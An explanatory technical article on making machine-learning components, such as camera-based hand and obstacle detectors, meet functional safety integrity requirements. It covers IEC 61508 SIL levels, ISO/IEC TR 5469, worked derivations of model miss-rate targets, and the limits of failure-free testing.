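# Making AI-based safety functions meet safety requirements: the methods and their evidence

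## Safety functions, integrity levels and the problem of learned software

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with machines that protect people by acting correctly at the right moment. Engineers call such an action a safety function. Examples include stopping a press when someone opens its door and braking a train before it passes a red signal. For decades engineers have built safety functions from switches, relays and ordinary program code, under standards that set how dependable the result must be. The most general of these is IEC 61508, and the standards for cars, machinery and railways share much of its method. Manufacturers now also want to use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out its rules, because a trained model can do some things that hand-written code does badly, such as finding a human hand in a camera image.

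Altendorf, a German maker of sliding table saws, sells a saw that uses a trained model to protect the operator's hands. The operator pushes the wood past the blade by hand and risks being cut. German trade and industry had 177 accidents on table-based circular saws between 2014 and 2017, according to IFA (2024), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) gives a far higher figure of nine reportable accidents per working day, or more than 2,000 a year, so the two counts must use different definitions. Two cameras watch the area around the blade, and the model searches their images for hands. When it detects a hand approaching the danger zone, the machine drops the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second, before the hand reaches it. This doesn't damage the saw or the workpiece, and the operator can raise the blade shortly afterwards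 and continue working.

In 2019 BGHM, the accident insurer for the German wood and metal trades, asked IFA to evaluate the design, and the two bodies wrote the requirements for it. IFA checked the design first at the specification level and then in a type examination, finishing by May 2022. Much of the testing covered skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position, all of which change how a hand looks to a camera. In daily use, the system has to find both of the operator's hands when they start the machine, or the blade will not start. A second person working at the saw should first check manually that the system finds their hands too. These checks show only that the system can recognise those people's hands on that day. The model does not learn from the checks or from anything else during operation.

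The system passed, but IFA classed it as an assistance system, not a protective device. Classing it as a protective device would have required proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for recognition based on machine learning. The ordinary blade guard, which the standards require, therefore had to stay. It also keeps chips and sawdust off the operator, which the cameras cannot do.

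This is a severe test. Operators often set the guard wrongly, and serious hand injuries still happen despite it. But a correctly set guard covers the blade whatever the hand looks like, and an inspector can see that it does. No inspection of a trained model gives the same assurance, and even a very low miss rate in tests is a different kind of evidence from an argument that covers every hand.

The saw has been on sale with the guard since May 2022, and BGHM certified the machine as a whole. Altendorf still described the camera system as an assistance system in spring 2026. Machines delivered since August 2025 have a larger AI database, which reduces unintended activations, and an option to switch the function off for defined tasks.

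### Terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the spinning blade. A hazardous event is one that may end in harm, such as a hand moving into the blade's path. The safe state is the condition the machine must reach to prevent that harm, here with the blade below the table. These terms come from IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, repeats most of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) contains the report's full text. In the same vocabulary, a safety function is one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event. The camera system addresses hands near the blade, so it cannot be credited with protection against flying chips.

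IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Safety functions belong with the guards and protective devices. The *IEC61508 Guide* distinguishes two requirements for each safety function. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and a risk assessment determines how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. For the saw, the first requirement is to lower the blade before a hand touches it. The second, the integrity requirement, limits how often the machine may fail to do so. Most of the trouble with machine learning concerns the integrity requirement.

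A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act, and the operating domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, describes a model that looks for defects in welds. Experts set limits on image brightness, image rotation (−30° to +30°) and shifts of the workpiece (up to 5 millimetres). The model's test results do not apply outside those limits. Altendorf states that the saw's system recognises "suitable" gloves, so some gloves presumably fall outside its operating domain.

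Safety functions can fail in two ways, which the standards treat very differently. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines a random hardware failure roughly as one that happens at an unpredictable time because a component deteriorates, as when a camera chip fails after six years of vibration. A systematic failure has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. If the saw's designers had forgotten left-handed operators, for example, its cameras might not see a hand coming from the other side. Every copy of the machine would then have the same blind spot from the first day, and replacing worn parts would not fix it.

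### What the integrity levels measure

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Cars have a comparable scale from ASIL A to ASIL D, and machinery has performance levels a to e. Each SIL corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The table below lists the bands that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give for railways, and its last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

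| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4 functions, while the management of the vehicle doors is SIL 3.

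The hourly figures apply to functions that face demands often or continuously. For a function that rarely has to act, engineers use the average probability that it fails when a demand comes, according to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* The glossary of the instrument maker PR electronics puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Hands come near a saw blade many times a day, so the hourly table would apply to the saw.

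Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent, far short of what these rates require. Accuracy is measured per input and the failure rates per hour, but a rough calculation shows the size of the gap. If hands approached the blade ten times an hour and the model missed one approach in a hundred, the saw would fail dangerously about once every ten hours, a rate ten thousand times the upper limit of SIL 1.

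The table's limits apply only to random hardware failures, though newcomers to the subject usually take them to cover failures of every sort. Engineers can calculate a figure for random hardware failures because they have failure rates for components and can combine them. They have no such rates for design faults. Bishop's *SILs and Software* recalls that the British safety regulator HSE introduced levels of safety integrity because programmable systems were likely to contain systematic design faults, chiefly defects in software. Yet IEC 61508 attaches no probability to those faults. The omission was deliberate and the subject remains controversial, as Ladkin (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* Instead of a probability, the standard uses a grade called "systematic capability", which expresses how suitable a component is for a safety function of a given SIL.

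Nobody measures whether SIL 3 software fails less than once in ten million hours. Its developers follow the methods that the standard prescribes for that level, such as reviews, coding rules and tests that trace back to written requirements, and an assessor judges whether they followed them. The working assumption, that software developed this way will fail no more often than hardware of the same level, rests on professional judgement and a long record of use, with rather little measurement.

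### Why learned software fits badly

The arrangement works only if developers can write down what the software must do and then check the code against it. A light curtain, a row of beams across the opening of a machine, can be specified in one line, which says that the machine must stop if something interrupts a beam. Nobody has written a comparable specification for recognising a hand. In machine learning, the choice of training data and the loss function that scores the model's errors during training take the place of a specification, and TR 5469 names this as the first of its problems for verification. The requirements are implicit in the training images, so an assessor cannot trace a piece of behaviour back to an individual written requirement.

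The usual method of addressing risks one by one also breaks down for a trained model, because engineers can't change its response to one risk in isolation. In conventional software, they match each danger from the hazard analysis with one or more countermeasures, and they try to keep the countermeasures from interfering with one another so that they can test each separately. If Altendorf's engineers found that the system missed tattooed hands and added a thousand pictures of them to the training data, retraining could also change how the model treats gloved hands or hands in poor light, so they would have to test everything again.

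Reading the code helps little, because what the model has learned about how a hand looks is stored in its parameters, which are numbers set by the training process. In a complex neural network, these are too many and too entangled for anyone to analyse. Another paper by Ladkin makes the same point about IEC 61508, whose techniques do not cope with "black box" software whose inner workings resist analysis (Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). Coverage measures are also less informative. Testers of ordinary software design some tests around the structure of the problem and others around the structure of the program, and because the two structures roughly correspond, a modest number of tests covers much of the behaviour. The two do not correspond in a trained network, so a test suite can execute every line of the program that runs the network and leave almost all of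 the network's behaviour unexamined.

These difficulties lie in the learned parameters and the training data. The compiler, the processor and the libraries that carry out the network's arithmetic are conventional engineering, and existing standards can handle them.

The remaining kind of failure does not fit neatly into either the random or the systematic category. By definition it is systematic, because a fixed network on working hardware gives the same output every time it receives the same image. If it misses a hand, it will miss that hand in the same image again until someone changes the model. But the same image hardly ever recurs, because light, sawdust and the angle of the wrist vary from one cut to the next. The engineer therefore sees occasional misses, at some rate, with no visible pattern. TR 5469 also observes that such models are often deterministic while their output seems probabilistic.

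One response is to treat the miss rate as a failure rate and compare it with the SIL table. This has some merit, because the demands on a saw arrive more or less at random and it makes no difference to the operator whether a dead chip or a blind spot in the model caused an injury. TR 5469 includes the idea of extending the statistical assumptions of hardware to AI, though as a relatively novel approach. Ladkin calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial, and there is a strong objection to it here. A chip's failure rate depends on the chip and its operating stress, whereas a model's miss rate also depends on the mix of images it meets. If that mix changes because a workshop installs different lamps or hires people who wear different gloves, the old miss rate is weak evidence of the new one. A statistical claim about a learned function is therefore only as good as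 the description of its operating domain, and somebody has to check that the machine stays inside that domain.

### The scheme of ISO/IEC TR 5469

Until 2024 the general standards offered almost no help with this. IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI, as André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA wrote in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, and some functional safety standards forbid the use of AI. TR 5469 was the first document from ISO and IEC to address the gap. As a technical report it contains guidance and no requirements, so nobody can formally comply with it. Ladkin adds that courts and other outside bodies tend to overlook this distinction and treat such documents as the profession's view of good practice.

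The core of TR 5469 is an example classification with two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on where the AI sits in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system in operation; can make the function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system in operation, without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
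| B1 | A tool during development only; the function developed with it can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | A tool during development only; no automatic decisions by the function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, thanks to sufficient separation |

The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear model whose parameters an engineer set by hand would qualify. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that together reduce the risk enough. Class III covers AI to which the existing standards do not apply and for which no additional methods can compensate.

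In TR 5469's procedure for class II, engineers divide the making of the system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. For each stage they decide which properties they want, such as robustness to noise, and then work down to detailed methods that can secure them. From the methods they derive acceptance criteria, which may include numerical thresholds, though the procedure does not supply these. They then have to make an overall argument connecting the criteria to a general principle of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

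TR 5469 gives no procedure for class III. It states that, at the time of publication, no set of properties with related methods and techniques was known that would reduce the risk sufficiently. This applies to every usage level from A1 to C, so it excludes even a class III component that affects the safety function only indirectly. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts are enough for any class because the AI component is separated from the safety function. Levels A1 to C also assume that learning has stopped before the machine goes into service, so a model may continue learning in operation only at level D.

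The saw fits level C. A note in TR 5469 assigns that level to any AI technique that clearly makes the machine safer, provided that the risk stays acceptable when the technique fails. The system IFA examined closely matches this description, because the guard already brings the risk to an acceptable level and the cameras reduce it further. If the guard were removed and the cameras alone protected the operator, the same software would move to A1. Its class is harder to settle. Image detectors of this kind are normally deep neural networks, which TR 5469 usually places in class II or III. The tests with soiled, tattooed and differently lit hands resemble the complementary methods of class II, and they were evidently sufficient for a level C function. For a protective device, IFA wanted proof that covered every hand and knew of no method that would provide it, so by that requirement the same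 model looks like class III.

The class can shift with the claim, which points to a weakness in the scheme. Steimers and Bömer criticised the scheme while TR 5469 was still a draft. They argued that the classes depend entirely on whether a technology complies with functional safety standards, and not on the features of the technology itself, even though the report was written because those standards did not address AI. They also objected that the usage levels ignore how much danger the whole machine poses, so a saw and a toy could both be A1. Both criticisms still apply to the published version. The scheme still has some use because it forces a manufacturer to say whether anyone's safety depends on the model, but it does not give each technology a fixed class that the manufacturer can look up.

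Ladkin has a different complaint, that the document treats AI as an oracle, a store of knowledge that other software consults for a prediction. This description fits a hand detector quite well, but not adaptive control of the kind used on the NF-15B, an F-15 fighter that NASA modified in the early 2000s so that a neural network could adjust the flight controls and keep a damaged aircraft flyable. That network sits inside a feedback loop, and its outputs are commands to the control surfaces. The passage Ladkin quotes describes an algorithm that queries a model, but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition refers instead to a model and its parameters, so part of the objection may concern an earlier wording. The distinction is still useful, because other equipment has a chance to intervene between a detector's error and any movement, whereas a controller's error produces movement directly.

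A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO and IEC first planned a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, but deleted that project in May 2024 and divided the work into three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to the notice for part 1 in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, manufacturers are to use the specification alongside the existing functional safety standards, so a saw maker would still have to meet the machinery standards. The examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. At the end of June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) warned that the content might still change, and in September Lefebvre Renard and colleagues described the specification as under development.

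In the meantime, engineers who want to use a learned component in a safety function have three main options. They can try to show that the model is good enough by setting a target for its errors, then testing it or proving properties of it. They can assume that it will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences with a monitor that detects problems, a simple backup that takes over, hard limits on what the model may do, or a second channel that works on a different principle. Or they can do both, as IFA did with the saw that reached the market, by testing its hand recognition as thoroughly as it could and leaving the guard on.

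## From a tolerable accident rate to a target for the model

A limit such as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour applies to a whole safety function. The people who train a model need a target for the model itself, such as the share of images in which it may overlook a person. Engineers derive this target from the limit through a chain of simple calculations, each of which rests on an assumption about the machine or its surroundings.

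### A worked example

A hypothetical driverless forklift brakes when a camera model detects a person in its path. The hazardous event is the forklift hitting someone. The risk assessment allows the function 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit of SIL 1. People step into the forklift's path about twice an hour, and each time is a demand on the function. The function may therefore miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ of demands, or one in 200,000.

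The engineers use the vehicle's speed and braking distance and the camera's frame rate to work out that the camera takes three images of each person while there is still time to stop. One detection triggers the brakes, so harm needs three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of three is p³, where p is the miss rate per image, and the limit allows p to be as high as 1.7 percent. A model with a miss rate of 1 percent passes. It fails on 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶ of the demands, which at two demands an hour makes 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, a fifth of the limit.

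Now suppose the model never recognises one kind of approach, such as a person bent double behind a trolley, and this kind makes up one approach in a thousand. The model misses that person in all three images. The function then fails about 2 × 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 500 hours, which is 200 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

| How the misses fall | Images missed | Demands missed | Dangerous failures per hour |
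|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One approach in 1,000 missed throughout, other misses scattered | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| One approach in 1,000 missed throughout, no other misses | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The first two models have the same average accuracy, 99 percent, but their accident rates differ by a factor of a thousand. The third makes only a tenth as many errors as the first and is still a thousand times more dangerous. This is because the accident rate depends on how the misses are grouped, which average accuracy doesn't measure. An engineer who doesn't know the grouping can assume only that three misses in a row are no more frequent than single misses. The target miss rate per image would then have to be 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 3,400 times stricter than 1.7 percent.

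Whether successive errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples from driving. Rain disturbs each image differently, so they treat the resulting errors as independent. If an oncoming car has a surface that reflects badly, the problem persists from one image to the next, so the error does too.

### The same calculation for a car

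Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car supplier Denso, did the full calculation for a self-driving car approaching a stopped car. Its detector processes laser scans ten times a second, and a tracking program keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case, at 40 km/h, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds causes a collision. That is five more scans, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

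They then measured the detector on scans from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe. It missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of ordinary scenes and 4.5 percent of crowded ones. They raised these rates to 6.7 and 11 percent to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 scans is about 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones.

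Almost nine tenths of the resulting crash risk came from crowded scenes, although these made up only about 4 percent of the data and the detector did no worse in them. Their share was high because the test set had only 67 crowded scans, so the allowance for sampling error was large. A developer who wanted a better figure would start by collecting more crowded scenes, which could improve it without changing the model.

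The final bound was a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. That number would be in the SIL 2 range if it were per hour, but at ten scans a second it amounts to about 8 × 10⁻³ an hour, or a crash roughly every 125 hours. The rate is high partly because the calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash. But it also assumes that misses are independent, which makes the rate too low. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

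They also counted only the errors that matter for the hazard. Overlooking a parked car at the side of the road did not affect the detector's score as long as it saw the car ahead. Standard accuracy measures count missing either car equally. The demand rate must also reflect that a missed object is dangerous only in some situations. For motorway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the share of time spent in each speed range by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation in that range, and works back from a target for the vehicle to an error rate for its perception.

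### Pai's method for aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the most explicit derivation, for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a faulty alert as minor and allows it up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. A fault tree, which divides the limit for a system among its components, gives the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With an average of two signs in a four-hour flight, this becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

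The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign, a number that follows from the taxiing speed, the deceleration, the pilot's reaction time and the distance at which the camera must pick up the sign. A simple rule confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six of them, so seven misses cause a failure. With p as the miss rate per image and C(12, i) as the number of ways to choose i images out of 12, the probability of failure is

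P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the test requirement at p = 0.1, where P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So on these assumptions, a model that misses one image in ten can meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. The result also depends on the formula. An earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson approximation and got a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections required. In Pai's formula, those values give a P of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

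The gap between 0.124 and 0.1 also determines how much data the developers need. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured average can differ from the true one, requires n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples, where ε is the tolerated deviation and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Pai takes half the gap, 0.012, for ε and 0.001 for δ, which gives 26,393 images. The images must be independent and representative, so 26,393 successive frames from a few taxi runs would not qualify.

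Pai assumes a faultless camera, uncorrupted data and no other objects that the model could mistake for the sign. The method also leaves out false alarms and misclassifications for now, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. The weakest assumption is that the 12 images are independent. Pai concedes that they are not, because they show the same scene moments apart, and defends the formula only for setting requirements. To check whether the detector meets them, engineers must use realistic image sequences, not the formula.

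This defence works if the engineers test against the limit for whole signs as well as the limit for images. A detector that failed to recognise one sign in a thousand in any image, and made no other errors, would miss 0.1 percent of images, a hundred times better than required. It would still miss five times as many signs as the limit allows. The image limit of 0.1 is useful to the people who train the model, but the safety claim depends on the test with whole signs. Testing against a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes far more signs than a development team usually has.

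### safe.trAIn and the driver as a yardstick

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with machine learning. The system has to protect people on the track as well as passengers, who could be hurt if the train hit a tree or a car. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) describes the difficulty of connecting the safety requirements to the model's metrics. The requirements specify functions with a SIL, whatever the technology. The model's developers have metrics and thresholds, but it is unclear what these are evidence for. The standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI fulfils a SIL, so the project had to work out the connection for its own case.

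The project took the human driver as its reference, under European rules that permit comparison with an existing system, and aimed for a system "overall as good as driver". Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, it chose a probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate. It set this probability at about 1 percent, based on the earlier ATO-Risk study and its own analysis, and then equated it with 1 − recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects.

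The equation holds only if recall is measured over the right unit. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. Of these, a sequence corresponds most closely to a demand on a train's brakes. safe.trAIn evaluates recall over a set of scenarios and uses the definition of the safety function to decide what counts as a hit or a miss. This avoids mistaking a good score on single images for a good score on obstacles.

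In another railway study, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) started from the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour for a slow freight train and assumed that obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day. The resulting target is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per demand, more than 8,000 times stricter than 1 percent, although both groups refer to ATO-Risk. They assumed an error probability of 4 percent for a single channel and calculated that six channels combined would meet the limit, assuming that their errors were independent.

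Most of the gap comes from the starting point and the demand rate, though the trains also differ. A system that misses 1 percent of obstacles stays within 10⁻⁷ misses an hour only if it meets an obstacle no more than about once every 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous running. Judging the 1 percent therefore requires knowing how often regional trains meet obstacles and how often drivers fail to stop for them.

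### From the operating domain to the data

Because a model's miss rate depends on the mix of inputs, the description of the operating domain has to include how often each permitted condition occurs, as well as a list of the conditions. Suppose the forklift misses 10⁻⁶ of demands in clear air and 10⁻⁴ in dust. If the air is dusty 1 percent of the time, the forklift misses about 2 × 10⁻⁶ of demands overall, which is within its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the warehouse changes its goods and the air is then dusty 10 percent of the time, the miss rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and exceeds the limit, even though the model is the same.

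Salay and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Engineers first list the conditions that make errors more likely, such as low sun, rain or crowded scenes, using a systematic method for finding what can disturb computer vision. They estimate how often each condition occurs from sources such as weather records or vehicle sales figures, and these estimates may differ by region. Then they assemble a separate test set for each combination of hazard and condition, measure the miss rate in each, and add up the results, weighted by frequency. For the forklift, the data requirements would include sequences of people walking, standing and crouching, in clear and dusty air, with enough independent people in each group to estimate a miss rate.

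Pai adds that engineers should include abnormal and borderline inputs in the description of the domain, because a failure on a strange input usually means the description was inadequate. The equipment that feeds the model must also pass it only inputs from that domain.

For cars, the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), has a clause on deriving safety requirements for AI. It covers refining the definition of the input space, restricting the output errors that matter, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Another part covers dataset requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each safety requirement on the AI must be linked to its data requirements in both directions. An assessor can then start from a group of images and find the requirement they serve,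 or go from the requirement to the images.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm demonstrate the derivation on a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The model could mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer the function there. Conventional hazard analysis assigned this hazard no ASIL because the driver remains responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that the hazard still needs safety requirements, because ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault, calls for further assessment whenever a hazard could injure someone and the driver might not be able to control it.

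They begin with a requirement on the vehicle, which must use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is inside its operating domain. To this they add requirements from four further sources:

- **Desired properties of the model.** Accuracy may fall by less than 1 percent when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, and at least 99 percent of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
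- **Safety analysis.** The model must report its confidence at least five times a second, and if this drops below 0.80 the vehicle must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
- **Known weaknesses.** The system must check the calibration of its sensors every ten minutes.
- **Measures in and outside the vehicle.** These include rules for the loss of a sensor and a map update every 24 hours.

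The result is nine requirements. The engineers test the system against them, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target such as 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85.

Unlike Pai's method, which calculates the threshold from the tolerable rate, this one sets thresholds by engineering judgement and uses the rate as a check at the end. That suits a system with many interacting measures, for which nobody has a formula, but it also makes it easy to write down inconsistent figures. If each of the five reports a second counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and 99 percent accuracy would permit 1,800 errors where the same requirement permits one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept, and it makes the steps clear, but the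 numbers should not be copied.

A more quantitative standard may follow. In September 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reported the start of a Chinese-led international project on AI safety in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a limit for automated driving of one failure in 10,000 operating hours. The standard is to break this limit down by scenario and allocate it to AI subsystems. The limit equals 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, ten times the SIL 1 ceiling, though it is unclear from the report whether it covers only dangerous failures.

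### The dispute over SIL numbers

Many safety engineers object to any comparison between a model's error rate and a SIL limit, because the limits do not apply to software faults. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German project ExamAI, makes this point. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a similar statement from the aviation software standard DO-178C, that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". On this view, a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ per demand does not show whether the model was developed properly.

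Braband and Schäbe (2020), who work for Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, argue the opposite in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, like fitting a line through points, and conclude that a model has a failure probability whether or not the standard provides for one. Part of the budget for random failures should therefore go to the model. At SIL 1 a function may fail on one demand in ten, and they suggest allocating 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. They divide the AI's share into 0.025 for misclassification and 0.025 for the possibility that the training sample misrepresented the population.

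Pai argues that a deterministic model can still have a failure probability because its inputs are random. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model is wrong, and it is valid only for the mix of inputs that those probabilities describe.

Braband and Schäbe attach strict conditions to their proposal. The training data must be representative, the model type must suit the problem, and the developers must weight errors by importance. Their worked example sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement whose distribution they assume is known, and even this requires a fair amount of mathematics. They then pose an open challenge to make a safety argument, under a recognised standard, for a classifier of points in a plane when the true model is unknown. If nobody can do this for two dimensions, they say, at least some kinds of AI cannot be used for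 safety functions.

The alternative to a numerical target is to prescribe development methods for AI at each SIL, as the standards do for ordinary software, but neither approach is enough on its own to achieve a SIL. ExamAI found that the prescribed methods would have to be as effective for AI as the established methods are for programmed software. The standards define no measure of that effectiveness, and the project doubted that this requirement could be met in practice.

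*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* takes a modest position between the two and uses the SIL figures as a rough guide to the size of the task, which is probably the safest way to use them. If realistic tests show that a model misses one demand in a hundred and the function is allowed to miss only one in 200,000, no amount of careful development makes the model adequate by itself. If the measured rate is below the limit, the model may still be inadequate, because the tests may have left out an approach that it always misses.

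Pai expects aviation regulators to assign a learned component both a level of development rigour, as they do for other software, and a numerical objective. The working group on ISO/IEC TS 22440 also wants more than good test results. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), a member of that group and head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, complained of people who put data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann wants them to manage their requirements and versions and to give solid proof that the concept is valid.

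## What failure-free testing can show

Once engineers have a target, such as at most one missed demand in 200,000 for the hypothetical forklift, they can test the function on many demands and count the misses. The best possible result is no misses, which sets an upper limit on the miss rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Suppose the function fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. It then gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out every value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

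p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the limit is about one failure in 1,000 demands.

| Target | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per demand (safe.trAIn's regional train) | 299 | 473 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand (Pai's sign detector) | 15,000 | 23,700 |
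| 5 × 10⁻⁶ per demand (the forklift) | 600,000 | 950,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ per demand | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The formula also works for hourly rates, with hours in place of demands. Showing that a function meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the least strict rate in the SIL 3 band, requires 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine. If the function rarely has to act, much of that time would not test it. For the freight train that Gleirscher and colleagues analysed, the same hourly limit is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per demand, which requires 2.5 million failure-free demands. A team that could stage one demand a minute around the clock would finish in just under five years.

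One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.74/n, because the test now rules out only the rates that would produce one failure or none less than 5 percent of the time. The testers must also fix the number of demands in advance. If they plan 3 million demands, see one failure and then extend the test to 4.7 million, a function with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Repairing the model requires even more testing, because the repaired model is a different one and its count starts again at zero.

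A function that meets the target can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷, ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁶, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3 million demands. A manufacturer that wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a function much better than the target.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 percent figure means a function worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the function has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit. To get that probability, an assessor also has to state how likely it was, before the test began, that the function met the limit.

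### The case against testing for very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from an aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. This implies an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see a failure with one machine, and 114 years with 10,000 machines.

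Even if developers repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, testing can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

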